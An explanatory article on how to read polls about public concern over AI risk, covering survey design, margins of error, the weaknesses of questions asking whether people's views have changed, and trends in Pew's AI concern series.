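# How reliable are polls showing shifts in public attitudes toward AI risk?

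## What AI polls ask and what a shift in attitudes can mean

Regular polling of the public about artificial intelligence is only a few years old. Two of the main American series began in 2021, and journalists now cite such polls as evidence that people have grown more worried about AI, or that a piece of safety news (news of AI incidents, warnings from experts or companies, or dangerous capabilities) has changed their minds. The polls can seem to contradict one another. In September 2026, YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), while Quinnipiac University Poll described one of its main AI measures as "little changed" since March in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

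Both reports can be accurate, because pollsters may have asked about different things over different periods, and "shift" has more than one meaning.

### Three meanings of a shift

A single poll measures levels, the attitudes people hold at one time, such as being "very concerned" about AI. A headline about rising concern usually compares two polls and describes net change, the difference between two dates in the share of the public giving a particular answer. Readers can easily take it to mean that people who used to be relaxed about AI have become worried. That is a claim about gross change, the share of individuals whose answer differs between two dates, in either direction.

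Net change can be zero even when many people change their answers. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people are very concerned in March. By September, 150 of those 400 are no longer very concerned, and 150 of the others have become very concerned. The share is still 40 per cent, so a headline could correctly report no change in the public as a whole, but gross change is 30 per cent because 300 people have changed their answer. Over several years, the share can also move without anybody changing their mind, because young people reach adulthood and old people die.

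To measure net change, a pollster must ask comparable samples the same question at two dates. Measuring gross change also requires interviewing the same people both times and matching each person's answers.

A claim that a particular event caused the shift needs another kind of evidence. Suppose the share of very concerned people rises by six points in the month after an AI company warns about its new model. To attribute the rise to the warning, researchers need to know what the share would have been without it, which they can only estimate. They mainly do this in two ways. They can show a news story to a randomly chosen half of their respondents and compare the halves, which otherwise differ only by chance. Or they can compare interviews from just before a real event with interviews from just after it, assuming that nothing else moved opinion in between. The experiment gives stronger evidence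 of cause, but it only measures the effect of reading a story inside a survey. The before-and-after comparison measures responses to a real event, but it can mislead if its assumption is wrong. If concern was already climbing, for example, some of the six-point rise would have happened without the warning.

### How a poll is made

A poll questions a sample of a population, such as all adults in the United States. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random with known chances. Quinnipiac dials random landline and mobile numbers and has live interviewers ask the questions, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that polls with the Associated Press, draws from a national list of households, each with a "known, non-zero probability of selection", and contacts those selected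 by post, email, telephone and at the door, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). An opt-in sample consists of volunteers. People sign up to take YouGov's surveys, for example, and the company chooses among them so that the sample resembles the public. Nobody knows what chance a given adult had of signing up.

Random recruitment is slow and expensive, so several pollsters do it occasionally and keep the recruits in a respondent pool, from which they draw a sample for each new survey. The British firm Verian built such a pool from the Royal Mail's address database and used it for an AI poll in December 2025 (Verian, *Polling Methodological Note*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2025), a research organisation in Washington, describes the procedure more fully. Pew has recruited members to its pool, the American Trends Panel, about once a year since 2014. For a survey on AI in June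 2025, it sampled 5,737 members, and 5,023 completed the questionnaire within a week, most online and some by telephone.

All respondents get the same questions in the same words, apart from small adjustments for the telephone, but pollsters often vary the order of the answers. On its main AI question, Pew Research Center shows some people "more excited than concerned" first and others "more concerned than excited" first, according to the programming notes of its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

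After the interviews, pollsters weight the answers to correct for the fact that some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. If people without a degree make up 60 per cent of adults but only half of the sample, each of them counts as 1.2 people and each graduate as 0.8. In practice pollsters balance many characteristics at once. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) lists region, gender, age, education, race, party identification and the result of the 2024 presidential election among those it uses. Pew also weights on religion, volunteering and how often people use the internet, among other things.

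The margin of error measures how far a poll's result may be off because of chance in which people were sampled. At the usual 95 per cent level, about 95 of every 100 random samples would give a figure within that margin of the result from interviewing everybody in the same way. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had 1,397 respondents, which gives a margin of 2.6 points for a share near one half. Quinnipiac published 3.3 because uneven weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians call this loss the design effect.

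The margin of error on a shift between two polls is larger than the margin on either poll, because both contain error. If the polls are independent, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Two polls with margins of 3.3 points each therefore need to differ by about 4.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. Pew's June 2025 survey had a margin of 1.6 points overall but 4.2 points for its 761 respondents under 30, and a comparison of two such groups of young adults has a margin of about six points. These margins do not account for badly worded questions or people who refuse to take part. The formula also assumes random selection, so strictly it does not apply to opt-in samples.

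Pollsters can track opinion over time with two basic designs. In a repeated cross-section, they ask a new sample the same question at each date, which shows net change. In a panel study, they interview the same people at two or more dates, which can also show gross change.

A panel study interviews the same people more than once, but pollsters also call a respondent pool a "panel". Pew drew its June 2025 and June 2026 samples from the same pool, and some people may have answered both times, but its published trend compares the share of one sample with the share of the other, without matching individuals' answers. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July, and matched their answers. Their main figure for change within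 persons is an average, in which a person who became more opposed to something cancels out a person who became less opposed. Calculating gross change from the same interviews requires counting everyone whose answer changed.

### What the questions measure

"AI risk" covers a wide range of questions, and the broadest measure little more than mood. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup, in partnership with Bentley University, asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Quinnipiac asks about harm and good in people's "day-to-day" lives and offers no middle answer. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) gave respondents a list of feelings, including "cautious", "skeptical" and "curious", and let them choose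 as many as they liked.

Answers to these questions can change independently. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, so someone who loses their excitement about AI but stays just as concerned may switch to "more concerned than excited". Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately in March 2026, and would have counted the same person as less excited but no more concerned. Mood questions also don't specify a danger, so one respondent may be thinking of homework and another of killer robots.

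Questions about jobs are more specific, but they also vary. Pew asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and Gallup asks the same about the next ten. Other questions are about the respondent's own work, and people answer them quite differently. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

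A smaller group of questions deals with the catastrophic harms that safety researchers discuss. It matters whether the harm comes from misuse, in which people use AI against other people, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes. Quinnipiac has asked respondents which worries them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. An extinction question is any question about concern that AI could end humanity or threaten its survival, and pollsters word it differently. The question behind YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* refers to AI causing the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's refers to future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", which is easier to agree with because AI could threaten human survival without ending it.

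Polls also ask about the speed of AI development and what governments should do. YouGov (2026) asked in May whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) uses a version of this question that also lets people answer "not sure". Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI was moving faster than people had expected, which measures surprise and not necessarily disapproval. On regulation, Quinnipiac asks whether the government is doing enough, and Annenberg asks whether it has done too little, too much or about the right amount. Answers to both regulation questions depend on events as well as attitudes. Someone who has wanted the same modest rules for three years may start to answer "too little" because the technology has advanced and the rules have not.

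A hypothetical example shows how a shift in opinion on one of these subjects can be reported as a shift on another. A pollster asks 1,500 adults in March and another 1,500 in September how worried they are about AI taking jobs and how worried they are about AI ending humanity. The share very worried about jobs rises from 35 to 45 per cent, while the share very worried about extinction stays at 20 per cent. The press release is titled "Serious worry about AI jumps ten points", which is defensible because job loss is a worry about AI. It comes out a week after several scientists have warned of human extinction, and a newspaper connects the two under the headline "Public alarm grows after scientists' warning". Every number in the article is correct, but worry about extinction, the subject of the warning, did not change. The article also implies that the warning caused the rise in worry, and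 the pollster had no evidence for that.

### The main recurring series

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that long series of comparable questions about AI are rare; most surveys capture a single moment. Two exceptions are questions that YouGov asks twice a year in the United States, one on whether workers fear the automation of their own jobs and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The Associated Press and NORC have polled on several aspects of AI, including how fast it is developing (Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Britain has fewer such series. YouGov also polls there, for example in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, and King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) contains the first findings of a new tracker covering the public, young people,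 students and employers.

| Series | Start | Sample type | Key question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 2021 | Probability, from a respondent pool | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned, or equally both? |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 2023 | Probability, from a respondent pool | Does AI do more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts? |
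| YouGov (US) | 2021 | Opt-in | How worried are you that your work could be automated? |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) | 2025; own-job question 2023 | Probability, random telephone numbers | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? |
| AP-NORC | AI questions by 2023 | Probability, from a respondent pool | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? (September 2026) |
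| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 2026 | Probability, same people re-interviewed | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? |
| King's College London (Britain) | 2026 | Weighted samples by the pollster Opinium | Will AI lead to widespread unemployment? |

A poll series may have changed its wording since its start year. Pew's November 2021 question briefly defined "artificial intelligence computer programs" and then asked about them; the present wording dates from December 2022. Of the American series, only Annenberg's reports how individuals' answers changed. The others compare one sample with the next, so they can show that the public's overall answers have shifted but not how many people changed their minds.

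## Asking people whether their view has changed

A pollster can ask people directly whether their view of AI has changed, or whether some piece of news makes them more or less concerned. These change questions are the cheapest way to look for a shift in opinion because they don't require an earlier poll for comparison. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) documents nearly 200 change questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. It recommends that pollsters stop using them, because people are bad at answering them and often answer a different question instead.

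### Change questions in practice

Some change questions are about change over a period of time. In November 2017, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more likely to believe someone who reports sexual harassment "than you were a year ago". Others are about the effect of an event. After three hurricanes hit the United States that year, pollsters asked whether the storms had made people more or less likely to think that climate change is happening. *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) reprints both questions. Pollsters could easily ask similar questions about AI, such as whether people are more concerned about it than they were a year ago, or whether a particular incident makes them more or less supportive of regulation.

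The main AI series mostly ask about people's current views, but in March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether the pace of AI development was "faster than you expected", not as fast, or about as fast. Fifty-one per cent said faster, 38 per cent about as fast and 8 per cent not as fast. To answer literally, people have to recall how fast they once expected AI to develop, and the question doesn't specify when. Many people probably never had such an expectation. It is easier to judge how fast AI is moving now and to answer "faster" if it seems fast.

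People can answer AP-NORC's question about how fast AI is developing without having to remember what they used to think. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64 per cent of adults said "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow".

In February 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,741 American voters about changes in their own lives. *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that 58 per cent said AI had made their life "noticeably different" compared with a few years ago, while 34 per cent said it had not yet altered their daily experience much. Such changes are easier to recall than a past attitude, because people can remember whether they used a chatbot at work three years ago. Even so, it is hard to infer a rate of change from the result. When Quinnipiac asked people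 in April 2025 and March 2026 how much AI currently affected their day-to-day lives, the answers were largely the same. Both findings may be right, since they cover different periods, but a reader who saw only the 58 per cent would probably have expected Quinnipiac's figures to rise.

### Remembering an old opinion

To say whether they are more concerned than a year ago, people have to reconstruct what they thought then and compare it with what they think now. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that people reconstruct a past opinion by starting from their current one and adjusting it according to their beliefs about how people change.

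Asking people whether their view has changed produces errors in both directions. People who think of their opinions as stable remember their old views as too similar to their present ones. The political scientist Gregory Markus found this in 1986 when he compared the political attitudes Americans remembered holding with the answers they had given years earlier. People who expect to have changed tend to exaggerate the change. In an experiment that Michael Conway and Ross published in 1984, students who had taken a study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Graham and Coppock cite both studies and a later review that concluded people can "err in either direction" when judging whether their attitudes have changed.

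Either error is plausible for AI. Someone who has come to dislike chatbots may believe they always did. Someone else who keeps reading that everybody is getting more worried about AI may assume they must have been calmer last year. In the second case, news reports of rising concern would lead more people to say their own concern had risen, whether or not it had.

Polls that repeat a question about people's current views offer a partial check on self-reported change. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 50 per cent of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026. If half the public had told a pollster in June 2026 that they had grown more concerned over the past year, these figures would be a reason for doubt but not a refutation, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become much more alarmed and still give Pew the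 same answer.

People can also disagree about a change when they have the figures in front of them. In *An Unclear Gap*, Roush and Sood (2026) told American Democrats and Republicans that unemployment had fallen from 5.0 to 4.8 per cent, and asked whether it "got better", stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned President Obama for some respondents and the Republican Congress of the same year for others. In the larger of two experiments, with 1,425 people, 62 per cent answered "got better" when the question mentioned their own side and 46 per cent when it mentioned the other side. In the smaller experiment the gap was only six points, which could be due to chance. The two versions differed in more than party, since one named a president and the other a legislature. Respondents didn't have to remember anything, so bad memory can't explain the difference. Some may have had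 different standards for what counts as an improvement, and some may simply have been supporting their party.

### Answering with a level

Response substitution means answering a different question from the one asked. In an example Graham and Coppock borrow from consumer research, a diner likes the service at a restaurant but hates the food. When asked only about the service, the diner rates it "terrible" as a way to complain about the food.

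When asked whether their view has changed, people can answer with how worried they are instead. For example, a pollster might ask a woman who has been very worried about AI for years whether last week's incident made her more concerned, less concerned, or made no difference. The accurate answer is "no difference", but that sounds as if the incident doesn't bother her. She can't choose "I was worried before and I still am", so she picks "more concerned", and the pollster counts her among the people whose minds the incident changed.

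Graham and Coppock's main example is a 2017 poll in Alabama, taken after several women had accused Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct against them when they were under age. JMC Analytics asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine per cent said more likely, 38 per cent said less likely and 33 per cent said it made no difference. Among evangelical Christians, more people said "more likely" than "less likely", and commentators were appalled that anyone could like a candidate better because of such allegations. Graham and Coppock think those who said "more likely" mostly meant that they supported Moore anyway.

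Some notation makes the difficulty clearer. Let *Y*(1) be the attitude that a person would express if they knew about some piece of news, and *Y*(0) the attitude that the same person would express if they did not. The effect of the news on that person is

τ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

A change question asks for the sign of τ, with "more" meaning a positive effect, "less" a negative one and "no difference" zero. But a person who has heard the news can only express *Y*(1). Nobody can observe their *Y*(0), the view they would hold if they had missed the news. They have to guess it, and their guess may be wrong for the reasons Ross gave. In response substitution, they skip the guess and report *Y*(1) instead, answering "more" if it is high and "less" if it is low.

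Even accurate answers don't show how much each person's view changed. Suppose a news story raises concern by one point on a seven-point scale for 60 people out of 100, and lowers it by three points for the other 40. If they all answer the change question correctly, the pollster will report that 60 per cent are more concerned and 40 per cent less, a balance of plus 20, although average concern has fallen by 0.6 points.

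To test for response substitution, Graham and Coppock reasoned that people would stop using the change question to express their level if they had already had a chance to express it. They showed respondents a piece of information, then randomly assigned them to answer either the change question straight away or a level question first. They ran this test with nine pieces of information, most about little-known state politicians. Answering the level question first reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. The share fell by 13.5 points among Democrats and 7.9 among Republicans, according to corrected figures in *Errata*, a later note on the paper. Among independents it fell by 2.2 points, but this estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero or well above ten. Independents may feel less urge to take sides, but the samples were too small to establish this.

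One of the nine tests resembles a poll taken after AI safety news. In May 2019, special counsel Robert Mueller spoke publicly for the first time about his investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. The next day, Graham and Coppock asked people whether his comments had made them more or less likely to believe a claim about Donald Trump's dealings with Russia. Among Democrats, 58 per cent of those asked this straight away said "more likely", compared with 42 per cent of those who had first rated how true they thought the claim was. The extra question therefore cut the share who said "more likely" by about a quarter. The experiment didn't measure how many of the remaining 42 per cent had really changed their minds.

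Quinnipiac asked its "faster than you expected" question directly after asking people how concerned they were about AI, which is the better order. The published results give only mixed support to the idea that worried people used the "faster" question to express worry. Women were more likely than men to be very concerned (44 against 32 per cent) and to say that AI was moving faster than they had expected (56 against 45 per cent). But independents were no more likely than Republicans to say this (50 against 51 per cent), even though more of them were very concerned (42 against 28 per cent).

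### The accusation against Tony Cornish

People report less change when they state their level first, but that alone doesn't reveal the true change. To measure it, Graham and Coppock ran an experiment alongside the questions, showing information to a random half of one group and comparing the two halves' levels. They did this for ten pieces of information, eight of which they had also used in the order test, making eleven across the two tests. They chose obscure politicians because the experiment only works if people don't already know the information.

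One of them was Tony Cornish, a Republican in the Minnesota legislature. All respondents read a short biography, which mentioned that Cornish had fought a sales tax increase and helped county attorneys win the right to carry handguns at work. Some also read that a Democratic colleague had accused him of making inappropriate sexual comments, and that he denied it.

Respondents who got the change question learned of the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support Cornish against a moderate Democrat. Eighty-seven per cent of Democrats said "less likely", while 57 per cent of Republicans said it made no difference. These results seem to show that the accusation reduced Cornish's support among Democrats and made little difference to most of his fellow Republicans.

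In the experiment, the reverse happened. Respondents rated how likely they were to support Cornish on a scale from 1 to 7. Democrats were unlikely to support him either way, averaging 2.66 if they hadn't read about the accusation and 2.68 if they had. Republicans averaged 5.32 without the accusation and 3.31 with it, a fall of about two points.

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
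| Change question: "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Change question after a level question: "less likely" | 63% | 38% |
| Randomised experiment: effect on support (1–7 scale) | +0.02 | −2.01 |
| Counterfactual questions: effect on support (1–7 scale) | −0.49 | −1.07 |

The groups were small. The change question was put to 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans without a level question first, and the experiment had 103 Democrats and 73 Republicans. The 95 per cent interval for the effect on Democrats runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the accusation may have slightly reduced Democratic support for Cornish. For Republicans the interval is −2.64 to −1.38, so he clearly lost support in his own party. The second row of the table shows that asking for the level first is only a partial remedy, because 63 per cent of Democrats still reported a change that the experiment did not detect.

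Graham and Coppock made 20 such comparisons, one for each party on each of the ten pieces of information. In 12 of them, the balance of "more" over "less" answers pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result. This count makes the change question look somewhat worse than it is, since many of the true effects were close to zero, and the direction of an estimate near zero is mostly due to chance. The size of the false reports is better evidence of the problem. After reading a list of the provisions of Trump's 2017 tax law, 70 per cent of Republicans said that it made them more supportive of the law and 58 per cent of Democrats said that it made them less supportive, but in the experiment the list had no detectable effect on either party.

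### Asking for two levels

Graham and Coppock's replacement is the counterfactual question, a pair of questions about the level of a person's attitude. The pollster first reminds people of the news and asks for their present view, then asks how they would have answered if they had not known about the news. The difference between the two answers is the person's own estimate of the news's effect. People no longer have to work out two attitudes and compare them in their heads, and because they have already stated their present view, they have less reason to express it in their second answer.

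In the last row of the table, the counterfactual questions correctly indicated that Cornish had lost more support among Republicans than among Democrats, but they put the Republican loss at about half its true size. They also produced a loss of 0.49 points among Democrats, where the experiment found none. Graham and Coppock had described cases like this one as too uncertain to tell apart from zero. The *Errata* correct that description. The interval for the Democrats' estimate runs from −0.71 to −0.27, so chance can't explain the error, which lies in people's beliefs about themselves.

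Over all 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate pointed the wrong way only three times. An ordinary poll should not expect to do as well, however, because of how Graham and Coppock calculated the estimate. Half of their respondents read the news first, gave their real *Y*(1) and guessed their *Y*(0). The other half gave their real *Y*(0), then read the news and guessed their *Y*(1). Averaging the differences over two halves of equal size gives

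½ × (real *Y*(1) − real *Y*(0)) + ½ × (guessed *Y*(1) − guessed *Y*(0)),

where each term is a group average. The first bracket is the result of the experiment itself. The counterfactual estimate therefore lies halfway between the correct answer and the difference between two sets of guesses, and it will often have the right sign even if the guesses are poor. For Republicans in the Cornish case, the experimental result was −2.01 and the guesses differed by only −0.09, which gives a midpoint of −1.05. The published figure is −1.07 because the halves were not exactly equal.

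After a famous event, everybody has heard the news, so a pollster has no uninformed group for comparison. The pollster can measure *Y*(1) but has only respondents' guesses of *Y*(0). The averages that Graham and Coppock published show what such a poll would have found in their experiment. Informed Republicans gave Cornish an average of 3.31 and guessed that they would have given him 4.48 had they not been informed. That implies a fall of 1.17 points, far short of the true fall of two points.

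A case about torture is more worrying. Some respondents read that President Obama had issued an order banning the CIA and other agencies from torturing detainees, and all respondents rated their support for such a ban from 1 to 6. Democrats who had read about the order averaged 4.69, compared with 3.87 for those who had not, so the information raised their support by 0.82 points. But when the informed Democrats guessed how they would have answered without knowing about the order, their guesses averaged 4.65. From their answers alone, a pollster would have concluded that learning about the order had made almost no difference.

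The informed Democrats may have kept their second answer close to their first because they wanted to seem consistent, or because they couldn't imagine not knowing. Either way, a small difference between the two answers can hide a real effect. In late 2019, Graham and Coppock also asked 4,034 people for their view on impeaching Donald Trump, and then what their view would be if they had not heard that he had withheld military aid from Ukraine. Seventy-two per cent gave the same answer twice. Graham and Coppock took this as a sign that people had understood the question and believed their opinion had other causes, but the torture case suggests that some of these people may have been wrong about what caused their opinion.

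The survey company SurveyMonkey also compared the two formats, on a subject closer to worry about AI. In *How to ask about attitude change*, it describes randomly assigning people to one format or the other and asking how the arrival of a new COVID-19 variant, BA.5, had affected their concern about the pandemic.

| Effect of BA.5 on concern | Change question | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
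| More concerned | 39% | 17% |
| Less concerned | 16% | 8% |
| No effect | 43% | 73% |

A newspaper could have reported that the variant had alarmed 39 per cent of people or 17 per cent, depending on which half of the sample it looked at. Sixteen per cent said that a new variant made them less concerned, which is also suspicious. A few may have heard that it was mild, but many probably meant that they weren't concerned about COVID. SurveyMonkey concludes that the counterfactual format is more accurate because it yields less change. This experiment alone doesn't show that, since the company had no measure of the true effect to compare with either figure. Given Graham and Coppock's results, the conclusion is likely to be right about the change question, but the true figure could lie between 17 and 39 per cent.

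### Trump's conviction and three different answers

Graham and Coppock could only check people's answers for obscure news. People might be better judges of how a major event has affected them, and Donald Trump's criminal trial in New York gave political scientists a chance to test this. When a jury found him guilty of falsifying business records on 30 May 2024, the researchers were in the middle of a long survey in which YouGov interviewed about 6,000 Americans every four weeks, so they could apply three methods to the same event.

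After Trump was convicted, the researchers asked people whether the verdict made them more or less likely to vote for him. Among those who had supported him before the verdict, just over 60 per cent said it made them much more likely to vote for him, and about 2 per cent said it made them less likely. Taking these answers at face value, they calculated that the conviction would have raised his support in this group by about six points.

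Some weeks earlier, before the verdict, they had asked people counterfactual questions: whom they would vote for if the jury found Trump guilty, and whom they would vote for if it found him not guilty. About 10 per cent of his supporters said they would vote for him after an acquittal but not after a conviction. By this method, the verdict should have reduced his support among his supporters by eight to ten points.

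The third method was to look at what the same people said before and after the verdict, which came during a round of interviews, when 38 per cent of respondents had answered. The researchers took everyone who had supported Trump four weeks earlier and compared those who answered just before the verdict with those who answered just after it. Support was 1.5 points higher in the second group, a difference small enough to be chance, so the conviction had almost no effect. Repeated interviews can introduce errors, for example when people drop out, but the researchers checked for several of these and the result held.

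Trump's support did not rise, as answers to the change question had suggested, or fall, as answers to the counterfactual question had suggested. If the people who had said they would desert him had all done so, support for him in this group would have dropped to zero. They had been less reliable supporters for months, and only about two thirds of them still supported him just before the verdict. The verdict did not widen the gap between them and his other supporters. Their answers to the counterfactual question seem to have expressed how weak their support was, which would be response substitution again, in the format that Graham and Coppock designed to prevent it.

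Part of the disagreement between the methods comes from what they measure. The counterfactual question compares a world in which the event certainly happens with one in which it certainly doesn't. Interviews before and after an event compare the world in which it has happened with a world in which people were still wondering. If they half expected the event, their earlier opinion may already have taken it into account. The researchers express this with *p*, the probability that a person gives to the event beforehand, and assume that the person's attitude at that time is a weighted average:

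*Y*(*p*) = *p* × *Y*(1) + (1 − *p*) × *Y*(0).

If nothing else changes in the meantime, the observed change is

*Y*(1) − *Y*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

If an event comes as a complete surprise, the change in people's views between repeated interviews equals the difference between what they think after the event and what they would have thought without it. If everybody saw the event coming, the observed change is zero. Asking people whether their view has changed is meant to measure the same change as the repeated interviews, since people compare their present view with their earlier one.

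The difference could be large for safety news. A man's concern about AI might be 3 on a seven-point scale if AI companies kept their systems under control, and 7 if one of those systems escaped and did serious damage. He thinks an escape is 75 per cent likely, so his concern is already at 6. When it happens, his concern rises by only one point, even though it is now four points higher than it would be if the companies had kept control. If many people think like this, polls will show little movement after a serious incident, and a commentator who concludes that the public doesn't care will be mistaken.

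However, expectations do not explain the failed forecasts about Trump. Some of his supporters had told the researchers that they did not expect a conviction. Their *p* was low, so the two quantities should have been nearly the same, but the verdict did not change their views either.

It is less clear how far the result applies to AI. By 2024 most Americans had held an opinion of Donald Trump for years, and few events could have changed it. Opinions about AI are newer and probably easier to change, so some people who say their view of AI has changed may be right. The Trump study also compared slightly different things, because a supporter can become more determined to vote for a candidate without changing his vote, and the repeated interviews recorded only the vote. The 60 per cent may have been sincere about their feelings, but a pollster would have been wrong to treat their answers as new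 support for Trump.

### Rewriting an AI question

On 30 September 2026, after what it called "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 per cent somewhat concerned, 14 per cent not so concerned and 11 per cent not concerned at all. This is a level question, and Quinnipiac did not claim that the warnings had caused the concern. A newspaper that wanted to know whether they had might commission a question like this:

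> Have the recent warnings about rogue AI agents made you more concerned or less concerned that AI could threaten human survival, or have they made no difference?

With 73 per cent of the public already concerned, response substitution alone could produce a majority for "more concerned". A counterfactual version, on Graham and Coppock's model, would look like this:

> 1. There have recently been warnings about AI agents acting outside human control. How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival: very concerned, somewhat concerned, not so concerned, or not concerned at all?
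> 2. Now imagine that you had not heard about these warnings. How would you have answered the same question?

Suppose 1,000 people answer both questions. The first answer is higher than the second for 120 of them, lower for 30 and the same for 850. The newspaper can then report that 12 per cent of people believe the warnings made them more concerned. It should keep the word "believe", because nobody has checked whether they are right.

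The pollster should also ask beforehand whether people have heard of the warnings. Those who haven't will learn of them from the first question, and will then have to imagine, for the second, what they thought a minute earlier. These people are better suited to an experiment in which the pollster tells only a random half of them about the warnings. To compare the level with earlier polls, the pollster has to ask a plain version of the level question before any mention of the warnings, because mentioning them could push up the answers.

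Pollsters will go on asking people whether their views have changed, because these questions are short and make good headlines. The answers are still of some use if the reader also knows each person's level of concern. Response substitution, in which people restate their general view instead of reporting a change, pushes people who are worried about AI towards "more concerned" and people who are relaxed about it towards "less concerned". It can't explain why a relaxed person says an incident has made them more concerned, though that person may misremember. A pollster who asks about the level of concern first can count these people separately, and a higher number after one incident than after another would be worth investigating.

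Polls would also be more informative if they asked a random half of the sample about one incident and the other half about another. The two halves will have similar levels of concern, so response substitution should inflate both results by roughly the same amount. If 45 per cent say the first incident made them more concerned and 30 per cent say so of the second, neither figure is a good estimate of how many people changed their minds, but the first incident probably had a bigger effect.

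## The same question put to new samples over the years

The basic test of net change in public attitudes is to ask a new sample the same question. People in a repeated cross-section don't have to remember an old opinion, so this method avoids the recall errors that affect questions about whether someone's views have changed. But the difference between the two results only measures a change in the public if everything else about the polls stayed the same.

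### What has to stay the same

The wording of the question, including the answers offered, matters most. When asking whether AI does more harm or good, Gallup offers a middle answer and Quinnipiac does not. The share of Gallup's respondents choosing harm rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, when 52 per cent chose the middle answer. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 55 per cent chose harm, so comparing that figure with Gallup's from 2025 would give a misleading rise of 24 points in a year.

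The preceding questions also matter, because someone who has just spent five minutes answering questions about AI and unemployment may be gloomier about AI in general. So does whether people answer online or to an interviewer, since some people give milder answers to a stranger on the telephone than on a web form. The pollster also has to keep drawing samples from the same source and weighting them in the same way. Suppose 40 per cent of graduates and 60 per cent of other adults are concerned about AI, and each group counts for half of the result, which is therefore 50 per cent. If the pollster then decides that non-graduates should count for 60 per cent, the result rises to 52 per cent with the same interviews. A change in who agrees to take part can have a similar effect even if the pollster changes nothing.

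No long series fully meets these conditions, so readers have to find out what changed and judge whether that change could have produced the shift.

### Pew's question about excitement and concern

Pew Research Center (2026) has put its main AI question to Americans six times.

| Fieldwork | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Known changes since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
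| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | (first poll) |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | New wording |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | None in wording, preceding question or mode |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Some interviews by telephone |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Weights matched to the 2024 election |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | No definition of AI before the question |

The share who are more concerned than excited has risen by 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) describe Americans as increasingly worried "over the years" and compare the latest figure with 2021. The comparison is correct, but a reader could wrongly infer a steady climb of about three points a year.

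The 14-point jump in eight months doesn't appear to come from a change in Pew's method. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) lists the same wording for both polls. Each time, people first read the same short definition of AI and answered the same question about how much they had heard of it. Both polls were entirely online, and the pool of respondents was largely the same. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023) reports that Pew invited all 12,932 active members of the pool to the August poll, and that only 571 of them had joined since December. At least 94.9 per cent of the 11,201 people who answered in August were therefore already members in December, so new and more anxious recruits can't explain the jump.

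The December survey also included questions about AI in hiring and at work, which appear in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023). In response, 32 per cent expected AI to hurt workers more than it helps them, and 13 per cent expected the opposite. If people answered these questions before the one about general concern, they probably reported more concern in December as a result, which would mean the true jump was larger than 14 points.

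Chance can't explain the shift either. Each poll had a margin of error of 1.4 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about two points. A Pew researcher quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* (2023) called the movement "a notable shift in public opinion", which seems right.

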